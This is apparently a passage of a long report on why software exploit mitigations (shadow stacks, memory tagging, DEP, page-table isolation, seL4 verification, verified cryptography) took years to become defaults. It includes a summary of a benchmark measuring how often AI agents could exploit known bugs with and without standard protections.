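Houy and Bartel give several reasons for the gap between Android and Linux. LLVM's CFI needs a final optimization step across the whole module, which takes much more memory and processor time. CFI also stops a program when it calls a function that doesn't exactly match the type the caller expects. C programs often run despite such mismatches, and Tice and colleagues had found many in Chromium. Google's engineers patched the compiler's CFI and excluded the functions that caused trouble. In Debian and Ubuntu, that work falls to the developers of each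 program.

### Why shadow stacks needed the processor

On x86-64, a call instruction writes the return address to the ordinary stack. A software shadow stack copies that address and, before the function returns, compares the copy with the address on the ordinary stack. An attacker can bypass this protection by using another thread to change the address between the check and the return.

Abadi and colleagues had avoided the race by loading the address into a register and jumping to it without a return instruction. Modern processors predict where returns will go and start work there early. Replacing returns with jumps prevents them from doing this properly, which slows the program. LLVM's developers considered that slowdown unacceptable and removed the x86-64 version in LLVM 9. They kept the version for Arm, where a call puts the return address in a register first. McGarr (2025) reports in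 *Out Of Control* that Microsoft also abandoned a software design after its own attack team found problems with it.

Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) removes the race by having the processor write the return address to both stacks on each call and compare the two copies on each return. Ordinary instructions cannot write to the shadow stack. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues, 2024) reports a measured overhead of 0.4% to 1%, compared with 2% to 3% for canaries in every function.

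Canaries remain useful alongside the shadow stack. In tests by Depuydt and colleagues, the shadow stack alone caught far fewer overflows than canaries did, because an overflow can damage other data without reaching the return address. They therefore changed the Clang compiler to place arrays next to the return address, much as ProPolice had placed them next to the canary. More overflows then reached the return address, which the processor checks, and the overhead stayed below 1%.

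### From specification to Linux default

| Date | Milestone for Intel's shadow stack |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | Version 1.0 of the specification |
| 2018 | Fedora starts building its packages with the necessary markings |
| 2019 | Windows 10 version 1903 supports it for ordinary programs |
| 2020 | First processors, Intel's Tiger Lake |
| October 2023 | Linux 6.6 supports it for ordinary programs |
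| December 2023 | Developers of the main Linux C library leave it off by default |
| July 2026 | Fedora approves it as a default |
| Spring 2027 | Planned release of Fedora 46 with the default |

Ducklin's *Intel announces exploit busting features in its next processor chips* gives the specification date. Intel announced Control-Flow Enforcement Technology for Tiger Lake in June 2020 (SiliconANGLE, *Intel launches new Control-Flow Enforcement Technology to protect against malware attacks*, 2020).

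Linux support came late partly because Torvalds found problems in the code and rejected it for version 6.4, according to Phoronix's *Intel Shadow Stack Finally Merged For Linux 6.6*. The developers had warned of "an unusual snarl of userspace compatibility issues" when they submitted it (quoted in Phoronix's *Shadow Stack PR For Linux 6.4*). In *x86/cet* (Lu, 2023), a C library developer explained that some programs crashed or misbehaved with the protection on, so users would have to request it.

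Fedora's *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* (2026) proposes to reverse that decision downstream. When a program starts, the loader will turn on the shadow stack only if the program and all its libraries are marked as supporting it. If even one library is unmarked, the program still runs, but without the protection. If a protected program later tries to load an unmarked plug-in, it gets an error. Package maintainers can turn the protection off for one application by installing a small file, and users can turn it off with an environment variable.

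Members of Fedora's steering committee at first opposed the change. In the committee's ticket, *Change* (amoloney, 2026), they worried about NVIDIA's graphics drivers and precompiled Python packages. One member wrote that people would say "Fedora is broken". Another pointed out that much of the desktop depended on Rust libraries, and the Rust compiler did not yet add the markings. The proposal's supporters replied that they had rebuilt more than 3,500 Rust packages with a modified compiler. About 30 had failed, none because of the shadow stack.

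On July 28, 2026, the committee approved the change 8 to 0, but moved it from Fedora 45 to Fedora 46 and required fixes for NVIDIA's drivers and the Python packages first. Fedora doesn't control the Python packages, so it has to persuade the people who set the rules for building them. *Building extensions with hardening flags (via manylinux)* begins that discussion and gives spring 2027 as the date for Fedora 46.

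Even then the default will have gaps. Firefox and Chrome are not yet compatible, partly because they generate code as they run. Distributions that use musl, a smaller C library, may wait longer. In *Re: x86_64: add CET shadow stack support*, Felker (2026) wrote that a new patch for musl would have to overcome objections that had blocked earlier attempts.

CET also covers forward edges through indirect branch tracking, which requires an indirect call to land on a special marker instruction. There is only one kind of marker, so this is close to the single-label check from 2005. Linux 5.18 added support for protecting the kernel's own code this way, as Larabel (2022) reported in *Intel CET Indirect Branch Tracking Submitted For Linux 5.18*. Compilers had been adding the markers for years, but ordinary programs still could not turn the feature on in May 2026, when Patel (2026) expressed surprise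 at this and offered new code in *Patch 0/7 Usermode Indirect Branch Tracking*.

The kernel developer Peter Zijlstra explained the delay in a reply, *Re: Usermode Indirect Branch Tracking* (Zijlstra, 2026). Several distributions had shipped early patches with an interface that the kernel's developers had hardly reviewed and later rejected. The distributions and the C library's developers wanted to keep it. The two sides were close to a workable design when the main developer's employer moved him to other work, and nobody took over.

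### Memory tagging

CFI and shadow stacks act after an attacker has corrupted memory. Houy and Bartel note that memory errors still accounted for most of Android's severe vulnerabilities in 2022, and they expect it will become necessary to detect the errors themselves in hardware.

Arm announced its Memory Tagging Extension in 2018. The processor stores a 4-bit tag for every 16 bytes of memory, and each pointer carries a tag in address bits that programs do not otherwise use. When a program requests memory, the allocator gives the memory and its pointer the same tag. An overflow into a neighboring object with a different tag causes a fault. When the program frees the memory, the allocator changes the tag, so an old pointer no longer matches. There are only 16 possible tags, so a random one matches about once in 16 tries. The processor also cannot detect an overflow that stays within the same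 16 bytes.

Google's Pixel 8 brought the feature to phone users in October 2023, but only as a developer setting that was off by default. GrapheneOS soon turned it on for the system. Both projects used the same phones, so the difference was how much testing and breakage each was willing to accept.

Apple went further in September 2025 with Memory Integrity Enforcement on the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It combines a stricter form of Arm's tagging with memory allocators that keep different types of data apart. It covers the kernel and more than 70 system processes by default, but developers of other apps have to opt in. Apple said the work took five years. The company controlled the processor, the operating system, the compiler and the release date throughout. Older iPhones cannot get the tagging through an update.

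### Intel MPX: the hardware arrived and the software did not

Intel had tried to support bounds checking in hardware before CET. Its Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) shipped in 2015 with the Skylake processors. MPX worked much like SoftBound, which keeps bounds in a separate table, but added special registers and instructions for the checks.

MPX had only four of these registers, so programs with many pointers had to keep fetching limits from memory, and the overhead remained far above 10%. To stay compatible with unprotected libraries, the processor let any pointer that such a library had changed access any address. This avoided SoftBound's false alarms but left those pointers unchecked. Like SoftBound's original version, MPX could not detect the use of freed memory.

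GCC and Linux added support for the Intel feature in 2015, but few developers used it. GCC's maintainers removed their support in version 9, in 2019. Linux's maintainers did the same in version 5.6, in 2020, because there was little reason to keep the kernel code without a compiler to produce protected programs. Intel dropped the feature from later processors.

Intel made both MPX and CET, and kernel support for MPX was ready much sooner. But CET's shadow stack had an overhead of about 1% or less and needed no new information about each pointer. Most existing source code could use it after a rebuild.

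### What hardware does to the timetable

Designing and making the first processors with CET took about four years after the specification was published. Linux support for the shadow stack took three more years, and Fedora's default is due about three and a half years after that. More than half of the nearly 11-year lag therefore came after the hardware was on sale.

Fedora's default will work only on Intel processors from the 11th generation or later and AMD processors from Zen 3 or later, so a computer from 2019 will never have it. That computer could still get a software protection, such as the canary, through an ordinary update.

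Processor support closed the race condition in software shadow stacks and cut the overhead to about 1%, which years of compiler work had not managed. It did not help with drivers, plug-ins and browsers that were not ready, and those caused most of the argument in Fedora.

Some of that work can start before the chips exist. Fedora began marking its packages two years before the first CET processors, so most of the packages were ready when the committee voted. The NVIDIA drivers and Python packages that delayed the default came from outside Fedora, where its build settings had no effect. A team that plans to rely on new hardware should look for such outside components when the specification appears and find out who can rebuild them.

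## Switching a protection on, and keeping it on

A maintainer can often make a finished protection the default by changing one setting, but dealing with the consequences is harder. People who turn on an opt-in feature accept that something may break. A default also reaches people with old programs they cannot replace, who will blame the product if those programs break. A working protection can therefore stay off for years, until leaving it off seems worse than the complaints. Microsoft probably turned on non-executable memory in Windows because of an outbreak of worms, and Linux developers turned on page-table isolation because of a processor flaw.

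### Non-executable memory on Windows

An operating system manages memory in pages and keeps an entry for each one in a page table. Microsoft's form of non-executable memory, Data Execution Prevention (DEP), uses a bit in that entry to mark every page that does not explicitly hold code. According to *Part 3* of Microsoft's guide to Windows XP Service Pack 2 (Andersen and Abella, 2004), if a program tries to run code from a marked page, the processor raises an error and Windows usually closes the program. If a driver tries it, the whole system stops.

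Two worms had spread through overflows in Microsoft's software in 2003, Slammer in January and Blaster in August. Microsoft had already released patches for both flaws, but many machines did not have them. An exploit mitigation can protect unpatched machines. Service Pack 2 came out in August 2004, a year after Blaster. Andersen and Abella name neither worm, but they defend the new crashes by arguing that malicious code could spread and do far more harm than closing a program would. The worms were probably not the only reason for the timing, since AMD and Intel had only recently begun to sell PC processors with the necessary bit.

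DEP caused problems for programs that generate code as they run. It also required 32-bit Windows to use a processor mode designed for more than 4 GB of memory. Some drivers failed in that mode, and some computers would not start. Microsoft changed Windows to hide most of the difference from drivers, but as a result Windows ignored any memory above 4 GB.

Microsoft also offered four policies, so that new programs could have the protection while old ones kept running. Microsoft's *Understanding DEP as a mitigation technology part 1* (2009) gives the defaults:

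| Policy | Programs covered | Where it was the default |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Windows components, and other programs that ask for it | Windows XP and Vista, for 32-bit programs |
| Opt-out | All except those on a list of exceptions | Windows Server 2003 and 2008, for 32-bit programs |
| Always on | All, with no exceptions | 64-bit programs on 64-bit Windows |
| Always off | None | Nowhere |

On Windows XP, the opt-in list contained 305 programs, all part of Windows. Most other software ran without DEP, so its faults could stay hidden. Microsoft's *Is DEP on or off on Windows XP Service Pack 2?* describes an add-on that crashed inside Explorer, the Windows file manager, which had DEP. A separate program that came with the add-on used the same outdated library but did not crash, because it ran without DEP.

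Always-on would have broken too many programs at first. Old versions of that library, which many Windows programs used, created small pieces of code in data memory. Under the opt-in policy, Windows could recognize this code and imitate its effect, but under always-on it could not. Microsoft Office could also crash when it opened documents with macros.

Coverage then grew one program at a time. From Vista on, developers could mark a program as compatible when they built it. Later, a program could also request DEP as it started and still keep the workaround for the old library, as Internet Explorer 8 did. By June 2009 the latest versions of Acrobat, Flash, QuickTime and Java also supported DEP. Yet the opt-in default for 32-bit programs on home and office computers had not changed in nearly five years. Microsoft could be stricter with 64-bit programs because few old ones existed. A new platform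 or a new version of an interface is a good place to introduce a default that would break too much on the old one.

### Kernel page-table isolation

By 2016, researchers had found several ways for an ordinary program to work out where the kernel was in memory, which defeats kernel ASLR. Linux kept the kernel in every program's page tables and relied on permission bits to block access. But the time the processor took to block an access varied slightly depending on whether the kernel address was in use, and a program could measure the difference.

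In 2017, *KASLR is Dead* by Gruss, Lipp and colleagues presented KAISER, a Linux prototype that gives each process two sets of page tables. The processor uses the full set while it runs the kernel, and a set that leaves out nearly all of the kernel while it runs the program. A small part must remain because the processor needs some kernel code and data to switch between the two. In one of the timing attacks, the processor took 12,282 cycles for an address in use and 12,307 for an unused one without KAISER, and 14,621 for both with it.

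The processor now has to change tables at each switch between program and kernel, which adds work. Gruss and colleagues measured an average overhead of 0.28% and a maximum of 0.68% on a desktop computer with a recent Intel processor, and they expected more on older machines. On May 4, 2017, Gruss offered the code to Linux's developers as an opt-in build setting (Gruss, *KAISER*, 2017). A developer who tried it on an older server processor found that building a kernel inside a virtual machine took about 10% longer. Gruss replied in the same discussion that the figures below 1% held "only for very recent platforms" and that his team had not run long performance tests on any others.

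According to *KAISER*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, the patch was not ready for the standard kernel. Dave Hansen of Intel reworked it heavily and posted his version on October 31. Hansen (2017) acknowledged that it slowed every request from a program to the kernel. His main addition was support for a processor feature that keeps cached addresses for both sets of tables, so the processor does not have to look them up again after each switch.

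Some readers still thought KAISER slowed systems down too much. On November 16, alkbyby (2017) objected in *KAISER*, a comment on LWN's article, that "in case" did not justify "such a massive price". Another reader replied that people found serious kernel flaws every month or so, and that attackers needed to know the kernel's layout to exploit them reliably. Both positions were reasonable given what the public knew at the time.

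By December 20 the page-table isolation patches were moving unusually fast. Corbet (2017), in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation*, estimated their overhead at about 5% and wrote that such a basic change would normally take years of debate. Several of the kernel's most experienced developers had reworked the 51 patches, and Torvalds had accepted some of the groundwork at a stage when he normally takes only important fixes. Corbet thought the work looked like a security fix that had to be ready by a deadline.

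The reason, a processor flaw called Meltdown, became public on January 3, 2018. On affected processors, a program could briefly use kernel data before the permission check stopped it, then recover the data from traces left in the processor's cache. The attack exposed passwords and encryption keys, not just addresses. Page-table isolation blocked it because the kernel's data was no longer in the tables the processor used while running the program. By January 5, Gentoo had a patch that turned isolation on by default in Linux 4.4, a two-year-old kernel series. That was eight months after Gruss's first posting and nine weeks after Hansen's.

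This case counts against the claim that performance overhead decides adoption. No one took up the patch for six months when its published overhead was 0.28%, yet developers made it a default within weeks when the estimate was 5%, about the limit under the stricter of the two views in the 2013 survey. By then the benefit had changed from hiding addresses to stopping programs from reading the kernel's memory.

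Performance overhead still affected the design. Hansen's addition reduced it, users could turn isolation off, and the kernel could leave isolation off on processors without the flaw. Overhead probably matters most when the benefit is uncertain, as it is for most exploit mitigations before a major attack. The emergency helped only because KAISER already existed. Its inventors had worked out which parts of the kernel had to stay in the program's tables and published working code. Few protections will have an emergency like Meltdown, but a team that keeps its prototype working and documents its overhead can act quickly if one comes.

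### Defaults that never reach the device

A default in a compiler or distribution protects only the products built with it. *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (2022) measured how many protections had reached routers, cameras, storage boxes and similar devices. Yu and colleagues downloaded 18,020 firmware images (the software a device maker installs) from 38 suppliers and managed to unpack 10,685, which contained about 3 million program and library files and 7,977 Linux kernels.

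The researchers searched for traces of each protection without running the files. A program with canaries, for example, contains a function that reports a damaged stack, so their tool looked for that function and checked that other code called it. For comparison, they examined 34,000 files from Debian.

| Protection | Embedded files | Average per supplier | Debian files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 29.7% | 10.7% | 85.3% |
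| Non-executable stack | 76.2% | 41.5% | 99.7% |
| Position-independent code, needed for full ASLR | 11.6% | 16.5% | 94.0% |
| Read-only tables of library addresses | 18.3% | 5.2% | 98.1% |
| Fortify Source | 22.5% | 3.5% | 55.6% |

Synology, a storage device maker, supplied almost half of the embedded files and used canaries more than most suppliers. Without Synology and QNAP, another storage company, the share of files with canaries drops from 29.7% to 3.28%. The average per supplier therefore better represents a typical company, though it gives a supplier with two images the same weight as one with thousands.

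Only the non-executable stack clearly spread over time, from almost no programs before 2010 to nearly all in the latest images. Yu and colleagues attribute this largely to newer kernels, including those with the 2016 fix for MIPS processors. Use of the other protections did not rise steadily. When the researchers compared the oldest and newest versions of 699 products, the share of files with canaries had risen in 83 and fallen in 121.

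The device makers' kernels were worse protected than their programs. Of the 2,831 kernels the researchers could check, 159 had canaries, and most of the others were too old to support them. On average, a kernel was more than five years old when the device maker built it.

Build tools were also out of date. Many companies use Buildroot, which assembles a small Linux system automatically. It did not fully support canaries until 2013, eight years after GCC's maintainers accepted them, and device makers were using versions that were five years old on average. A company using a version of that age would have got canaries from Buildroot in about 2018, a total delay of 13 years.

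Device makers also copy finished files from one product to another. Only 8.9% of the files were distinct, so each distinct file appeared about 11 times on average. Suppliers share files with each other too, and most of the protections were rarer in those shared files. A company that receives a library without its source code cannot add canaries to it.

Overhead may be another reason. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, all five protections together slowed the test programs by 10.9% and made the files 17.3% larger. Yu and colleagues deliberately did not contact the companies, so these reasons are inferences from the files. The evidence for old tools and copied files is strong, but the evidence that companies rejected the protections because of overhead is much weaker, since many may never have considered them.

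A newer measurement covers the firmware that starts a PC before its operating system loads. Binarly's *Missing Mitigations* (2025) reports a scan of 5,477 recent firmware images containing more than 2.3 million modules. Only 0.12% of the modules had canaries, and only 9.38% of the images had a correct policy for non-executable memory. Binarly sells the scanning tool it used, so it has an interest in finding gaps.

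Even so, its explanation is convincing. PC makers base their firmware on shared reference code, which left canaries off for nearly all processors until February 2025 and set the correct memory policy only for Arm. All the Arm images in the scan had that policy, so the companies had mostly kept the defaults they received.

Binarly also found protections that were present but useless. Some modules checked their canary and then called an error function that did nothing. Nearly every image had a setting meant to make data non-executable in its built-in modules, but 68% of the modules Binarly examined had a layout that prevented this. Anyone measuring coverage should test whether a protection works, as well as whether it is on.

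### When the assumptions change

A protection that worked when it became a default can stop working because the software around it has changed. In *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026) call a defense fragile if it can fail when its designers' assumptions no longer hold. They mapped the steps in memory attacks and marked which steps each of 40 defenses blocks and which it relies on something else to block. A program then checked whether an attacker could still reach a goal by another route.

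Mixing programming languages caused one such failure. Developers often convert C or C++ programs one part at a time to Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. CFI can protect the C part from hijacking and Rust can protect its own part, but the combined program may still be vulnerable because the Rust code relies on data that the C code can corrupt. Researchers found 55 minimal sets of defenses that blocked every attack in their model for C code alone, but only four of those sets still did so when the C code was combined with Rust.

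Moving software to a new type of processor can have a similar effect. CFI relies on non-executable data and read-only code, which PCs normally have. Graphics processors, which run much of today's AI software, lack both. In the model, every defense that only prevents hijacking became fragile on these processors, while defenses that stop memory errors earlier were unaffected.

These results are about designs, and a gap in the model is not a working attack. The researchers also had to enter each defense's assumptions by hand, so a mistake there would change the results. But the method suggests that maintainers could write down what a protection depends on and check that list whenever someone adds a language, a processor or another defense.

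Attackers change too. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could turn known bugs into attacks that run unauthorized code. Each agent had two hours per bug, and the 898 real bugs came from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The researchers first turned off standard protections such as canaries and ASLR, then repeated the successful attempts with the protections on.

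| Model | Successes without protections | Successes with protections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models together | 38 | 0 |
| Total | 369 | 69 |

The total, which counts a bug once for each model that exploited it, fell by 81%. Some of the fall may be chance, because an agent that succeeded once might have failed on a second try even without the protections. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues did not retry the bugs that an agent had failed to exploit the first time, and Claude Mythos Preview exploited more bugs in the test without protections when it had a six-hour limit.

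These protections, some of them more than 20 years old, still stopped most of the attacks. The strongest model still succeeded with 29% of the attacks that had worked without them, compared with 6% for GPT-5.4. AI companies have released stronger models since the May 2026 test, so these defaults may already stop a smaller share of attacks.

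## Carrying a verified kernel into products: seL4

A proof can rule out in advance the bugs that canaries and ASLR leave in place, and it adds nothing to a program's running time. In July 2009, a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished proving that the seL4 kernel's code meets its specification. The kernel now runs in cars, aviation equipment and military systems, but no widely used desktop, server or phone system has adopted it as its main kernel.

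seL4 is a microkernel. A system like Linux keeps its drivers, file systems and networking in the kernel, which comes to tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel leaves all of that to ordinary programs and keeps only the parts that need full control of the processor, such as assigning memory, switching between programs and passing messages. In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code.

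### Three descriptions of one kernel

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. All three descriptions are written in the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step.

1. The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does, but not how.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team first wrote it in Haskell, a language closer to mathematics than C, so that they could run it on a simulated machine. A tool then translated it for the proof.
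3. The C code is the kernel itself. The team wrote it by hand for speed, and another tool read it into Isabelle/HOL using a precise model of the C language.

The scheduler, which decides what runs next, is described differently at each level. In the abstract specification, the kernel may pick any program that is ready to run, or none. In the executable specification, the kernel searches queues from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first program that is ready. The C code stores those queues as arrays and linked lists.

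A lower level refines a higher one if it never does anything the higher one forbids. Taking the first ready program from the top queue is one way of picking "any program that is ready", so it is allowed. To prove this for the whole kernel, the team defined a relation R that matches the states of two levels. For example, R matches a set of ready programs with a linked list that contains exactly those programs. They then proved the following for every operation:

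- Suppose the lower level is in state s, the higher level is in state σ, and R matches them.
- If the lower level can move from s to s′, the higher level can move from σ to some σ′ that R matches with s′.

Therefore, if the two levels start in matching states, they stay matched however long the kernel runs. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification too. The model lets ordinary programs do anything with the memory and registers they can reach, so the proof also covers malicious programs. If its assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, send it into an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

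Proving invariants, which are facts that must stay true after every operation, accounted for 80% of the work of linking the top two levels. The team proved more than 150 of them. A simple one is that the backward links in a list agree with the forward links.

Verifying the C code also exposed 144 defects that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and a port to another processor had turned up 16 before verification began in earnest. Many of the defects were simple typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they could often crash the kernel or open a security hole.

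### Later proofs and remaining gaps

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the roughly 1,200 lines of startup code, the processor cache handling and the hardware were all correct. It also did not show that the specification was secure, since a kernel can correctly implement a specification that allows something harmful.

Between 2011 and 2013 the team dealt with part of this by proving integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality, meaning that it cannot learn data without permission. For binary correctness, they built a tool that proves that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code does, so a compiler bug can no longer change the kernel's behavior undetected. The integrity and confidentiality proofs hold only if the system's designer assigns suitable permissions, because seL4 enforces whatever permissions it is given.

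Each proof applies to particular processors and build options. The original one was for an older type of 32-bit Arm processor. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, the type in current phones, was complete only in 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, lists what is still outside the proofs:

- the startup code and the small amount of assembly code
- faults in the hardware
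- kernels that run on more than one processor core
- information that leaks through the time an operation takes

The proofs also don't cover the programs that run on seL4. An attacker can still take over a buggy web server, but cannot then use the kernel to reach anything else.

These gaps matter in practice. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation released seL4 17.0.0 to fix problems in unverified versions of the kernel, after an audit that also covered the unproved code in verified versions. Anthropic had reported several of the problems, and some of the changes affected security. Anyone buying a product "based on seL4" should therefore ask which processor and build options it uses, and whether the proofs cover them.

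### Eleven person-years or twenty

Two figures for the cost of the proof are in circulation, and both come from the 2009 paper.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools, libraries and the model of C | about 9 |
| The proof of seL4 itself | about 11 |
| All proof work | about 20 |

Heiser uses 11 person-years and notes that this figure leaves out the reusable tools. The higher figure is the better guide for a team that has to build its own tools, and the lower one for a team that can borrow them. The developers expected that proving a second kernel of the same kind would take only 6 person-years. None of these figures covers work after 2009, and the proof has since grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million.

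The developers compared this with a conventional high-level security evaluation, which costs $10,000 per line of code by an industry rule of thumb. At that rate, evaluating seL4 would have cost $87 million and would not have produced a proof. The proof was cheap by comparison, but few products need such an evaluation.

### Why speed counted as much as the proof

When the project began in 2004, its goal was a verified kernel no more than 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time, according to the seL4 Foundation. In a microkernel, a program reads a file by sending a message to the file system and waiting for a reply, so slow messages slow down the whole system. Earlier researchers had given up speed by simplifying their kernels to make the proofs manageable. In the 1970s, such simplifications made a kernel at the University of California, Los Angeles, about ten times slower.

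Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for a one-way message in seL4. OKL4, a commercial relative with a hand-written assembly routine for this job, took 206 on the same hardware. seL4 was therefore 8.7% slower, just inside the goal. Its fast C routine for messages was not yet part of the proof, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the team verified it later. The test measured a best case, with all the data already in the processor's cache, so it doesn't measure the overhead in a complete product.

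In *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)*, Andronick (2019) considers this equal attention to speed a key reason companies later used seL4. She led the group that built the kernel, and she credits the group's habit of putting kernel developers and proof specialists in one team, preferably on one floor. Someone who wanted to simplify the code for a proof could walk over and ask how the change would affect performance.

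### From a helicopter to an electric car

The best-known trials of seL4 were part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program of the US military research agency DARPA. The seL4 team worked with Boeing and other partners on vehicles that attackers could already break into, including a helicopter that can fly without a pilot and a self-driving Army truck.

The partners divided the software into components and used seL4 to isolate them, rather than trying to verify all of it. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) illustrates the method with a vehicle computer. The radio driver, the encryption and the connection to the vehicle's controls are separate components, while an untrusted copy of Linux runs the camera and Wi-Fi. Components can communicate only through connections the designer has drawn, which the team's tools turn into permissions that seL4 enforces.

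The redesigned vehicles resisted attacks by professional penetration testers. On the helicopter, the testers started with full control of a non-critical part of the software and still could not reach the parts that flew it. In 2021, visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON were invited to steal a drone protected by seL4, and nobody did. Failed attacks are weaker evidence than a proof, and most of the accounts come from people who built seL4. Still, the results suggest that verifying a small part can protect a much larger system if that part controls all communication.

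The team released the code and proofs as open source on July 29, 2014, five years after finishing the first proof. Andronick thinks this helped because moving to seL4 means redesigning a product, and companies wanted to experiment before committing. In 2020 the developers began setting up the seL4 Foundation to fund and coordinate shared work.

By 2026, seL4's named users included the Chinese car maker NIO, which introduced it in the Onvo L60 in 2024, and MEP, which makes a system for voice calls between aircraft and the ground. Heiser also mentions unnamed national security systems. Someone who buys an Onvo L60 gets the verified kernel without asking for it, so it is a default protection in that car. About 15 years passed between the finished proof and this first mass-produced car.

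The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been one of the most persistent users of seL4. *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (seL4 Foundation, 2026) outlines the agency's September talk on ten years of work with the kernel. The NCSC began looking at seL4 in 2016, first to understand what the proofs guaranteed and how they fitted its own process for approving secure systems. It then invested in the surrounding tools, and over the last few years it has been building products. In 2022 it said that seL4 had saved money by replacing some of the special hardware the agency used to keep parts of a system separate. Adoption took years even though the NCSC was an expert customer with a clear need, an expensive alternative to replace and no objection to a proof.

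Claims about billions of "L4" devices usually refer to kernels other than seL4. L4 is a family of microkernels that share a design, and most of them have no proof that their code is correct. Open Kernel Labs, the company behind OKL4, reported in 2012 that its software had shipped in more than 1.5 billion mobile devices. Those shipments show that a small, fast kernel can sell in large numbers, but they are not evidence of demand for verification. QNX, an unverified microkernel outside the L4 family, is in more than 275 million cars, according to another talk at the 2026 conference.

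### Why general-purpose systems did not adopt it

seL4 meets the speed requirement from the 2013 survey, but not the requirement that existing software should work unchanged. Adding a stack canary to a program takes one compiler option. Moving a product to seL4 means replacing the kernel and everything that depends on it. seL4 comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Even a system in which one program calls another needs about 50 kernel objects that somebody has to set up.

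Few people know how to build products on seL4 well. Heiser reports that most successful deployments either involved seL4's creators or came from companies that had hired several graduates of his university. He expects ready-made systems to solve this problem, such as the commercial Kry10 OS and his own group's LionsOS. A second-year student wrote an Ethernet driver for LionsOS in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same chip. A product can also run an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 isolates from the rest of the system.

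A virtual machine is less useful on an ordinary desktop. The LionsOS developers can now run Windows in one, but an attacker who breaks into Windows still gets the user's files inside it. To protect those files, somebody would have to split Windows or its applications into isolated parts, as the HACMS partners did with their vehicles.

Verifying a general-purpose kernel directly would take far more work. Heiser cites research showing that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times the size of seL4's would need 100 times the work, or about 1,100 person-years at the 2009 rate. Dividing the kernel into ten equal, independent modules would reduce that to 110 person-years, but a kernel's parts depend on one another too much to be divided this way.

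Changes to the code are expensive too, as the team found while seL4 was still growing:

| Change to the kernel | Proof work |
|---|---|
| A new request that combines several existing ones | Less than a week for one person |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message, less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, address spaces and page tables | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

The second change was small, but it broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on. Andronick explains that when a change breaks a proof, the developers hold it back until a team has repaired the proof. That delay is tolerable in a small kernel with few features, but Linux takes in thousands of changes for each release, from companies that want their hardware to work now. Verification does save some work, because a verified kernel no longer needs fixes for bugs in the code that the proof covers.

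Regulation has not helped much so far. The organizers of a panel at the 2026 conference described a deadlock in which companies won't invest in verification until there is a market, there will be no market until authorities require it, and authorities won't require something so immature. Andronick has had some success with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027. She proposed three additions to the draft standard for operating systems that included formal verification as a way to reduce certain risks, and the drafters accepted all three. Without them, the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to run a tool that looks for memory errors the proof had already ruled out.

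### Verified code inside ordinary browsers

Most people who use verified software got it through a browser update. In November 2017, Mozilla shipped Firefox 57 with a verified version of Curve25519, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. The code came from HACL*, a library developed largely at Inria, a French research institute. The researchers wrote and verified the code in a language designed for proofs, then used a tool to translate it into C that Mozilla's developers could review and build like any other file.

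Google followed in early 2018, when it added code from Fiat Cryptography, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to BoringSSL, Chrome's cryptographic library. This kind of cryptography needs fast arithmetic on very large numbers, and programmers used to write that code by hand for each method and type of processor. Fiat Cryptography generates the C code together with a proof that it is correct.

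Both cases avoided the obstacles that held seL4 back. The new code took the same inputs and returned the same outputs as the functions it replaced, so nobody had to redesign the browser. It was also fast enough to use. Its specification was mathematics that everyone already agreed on and that rarely changes, so the proofs needed little upkeep. Mozilla and Google could already deliver it to hundreds of millions of people.

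In exchange, the proofs cover very little. They rule out arithmetic errors in a few functions, but an attacker can still look for memory errors in the browser's millions of other lines. Even so, this is the more promising route to a default for a team with a verified component. The team can look for a small, precisely defined function that a popular product already contains and that would be dangerous to get wrong.

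### Proofs written by AI

AI has since greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross, a developer of Fiat Cryptography, took part.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it enormous numbers of generated inputs. Each test is a small program that passes its input to a library. The researchers automatically turned these tests into statements to prove. Each statement requires the compiled program to finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on every input under 64 MB, whereas a test tries millions of inputs. Claude then wrote the proofs, 239 in all according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details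 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

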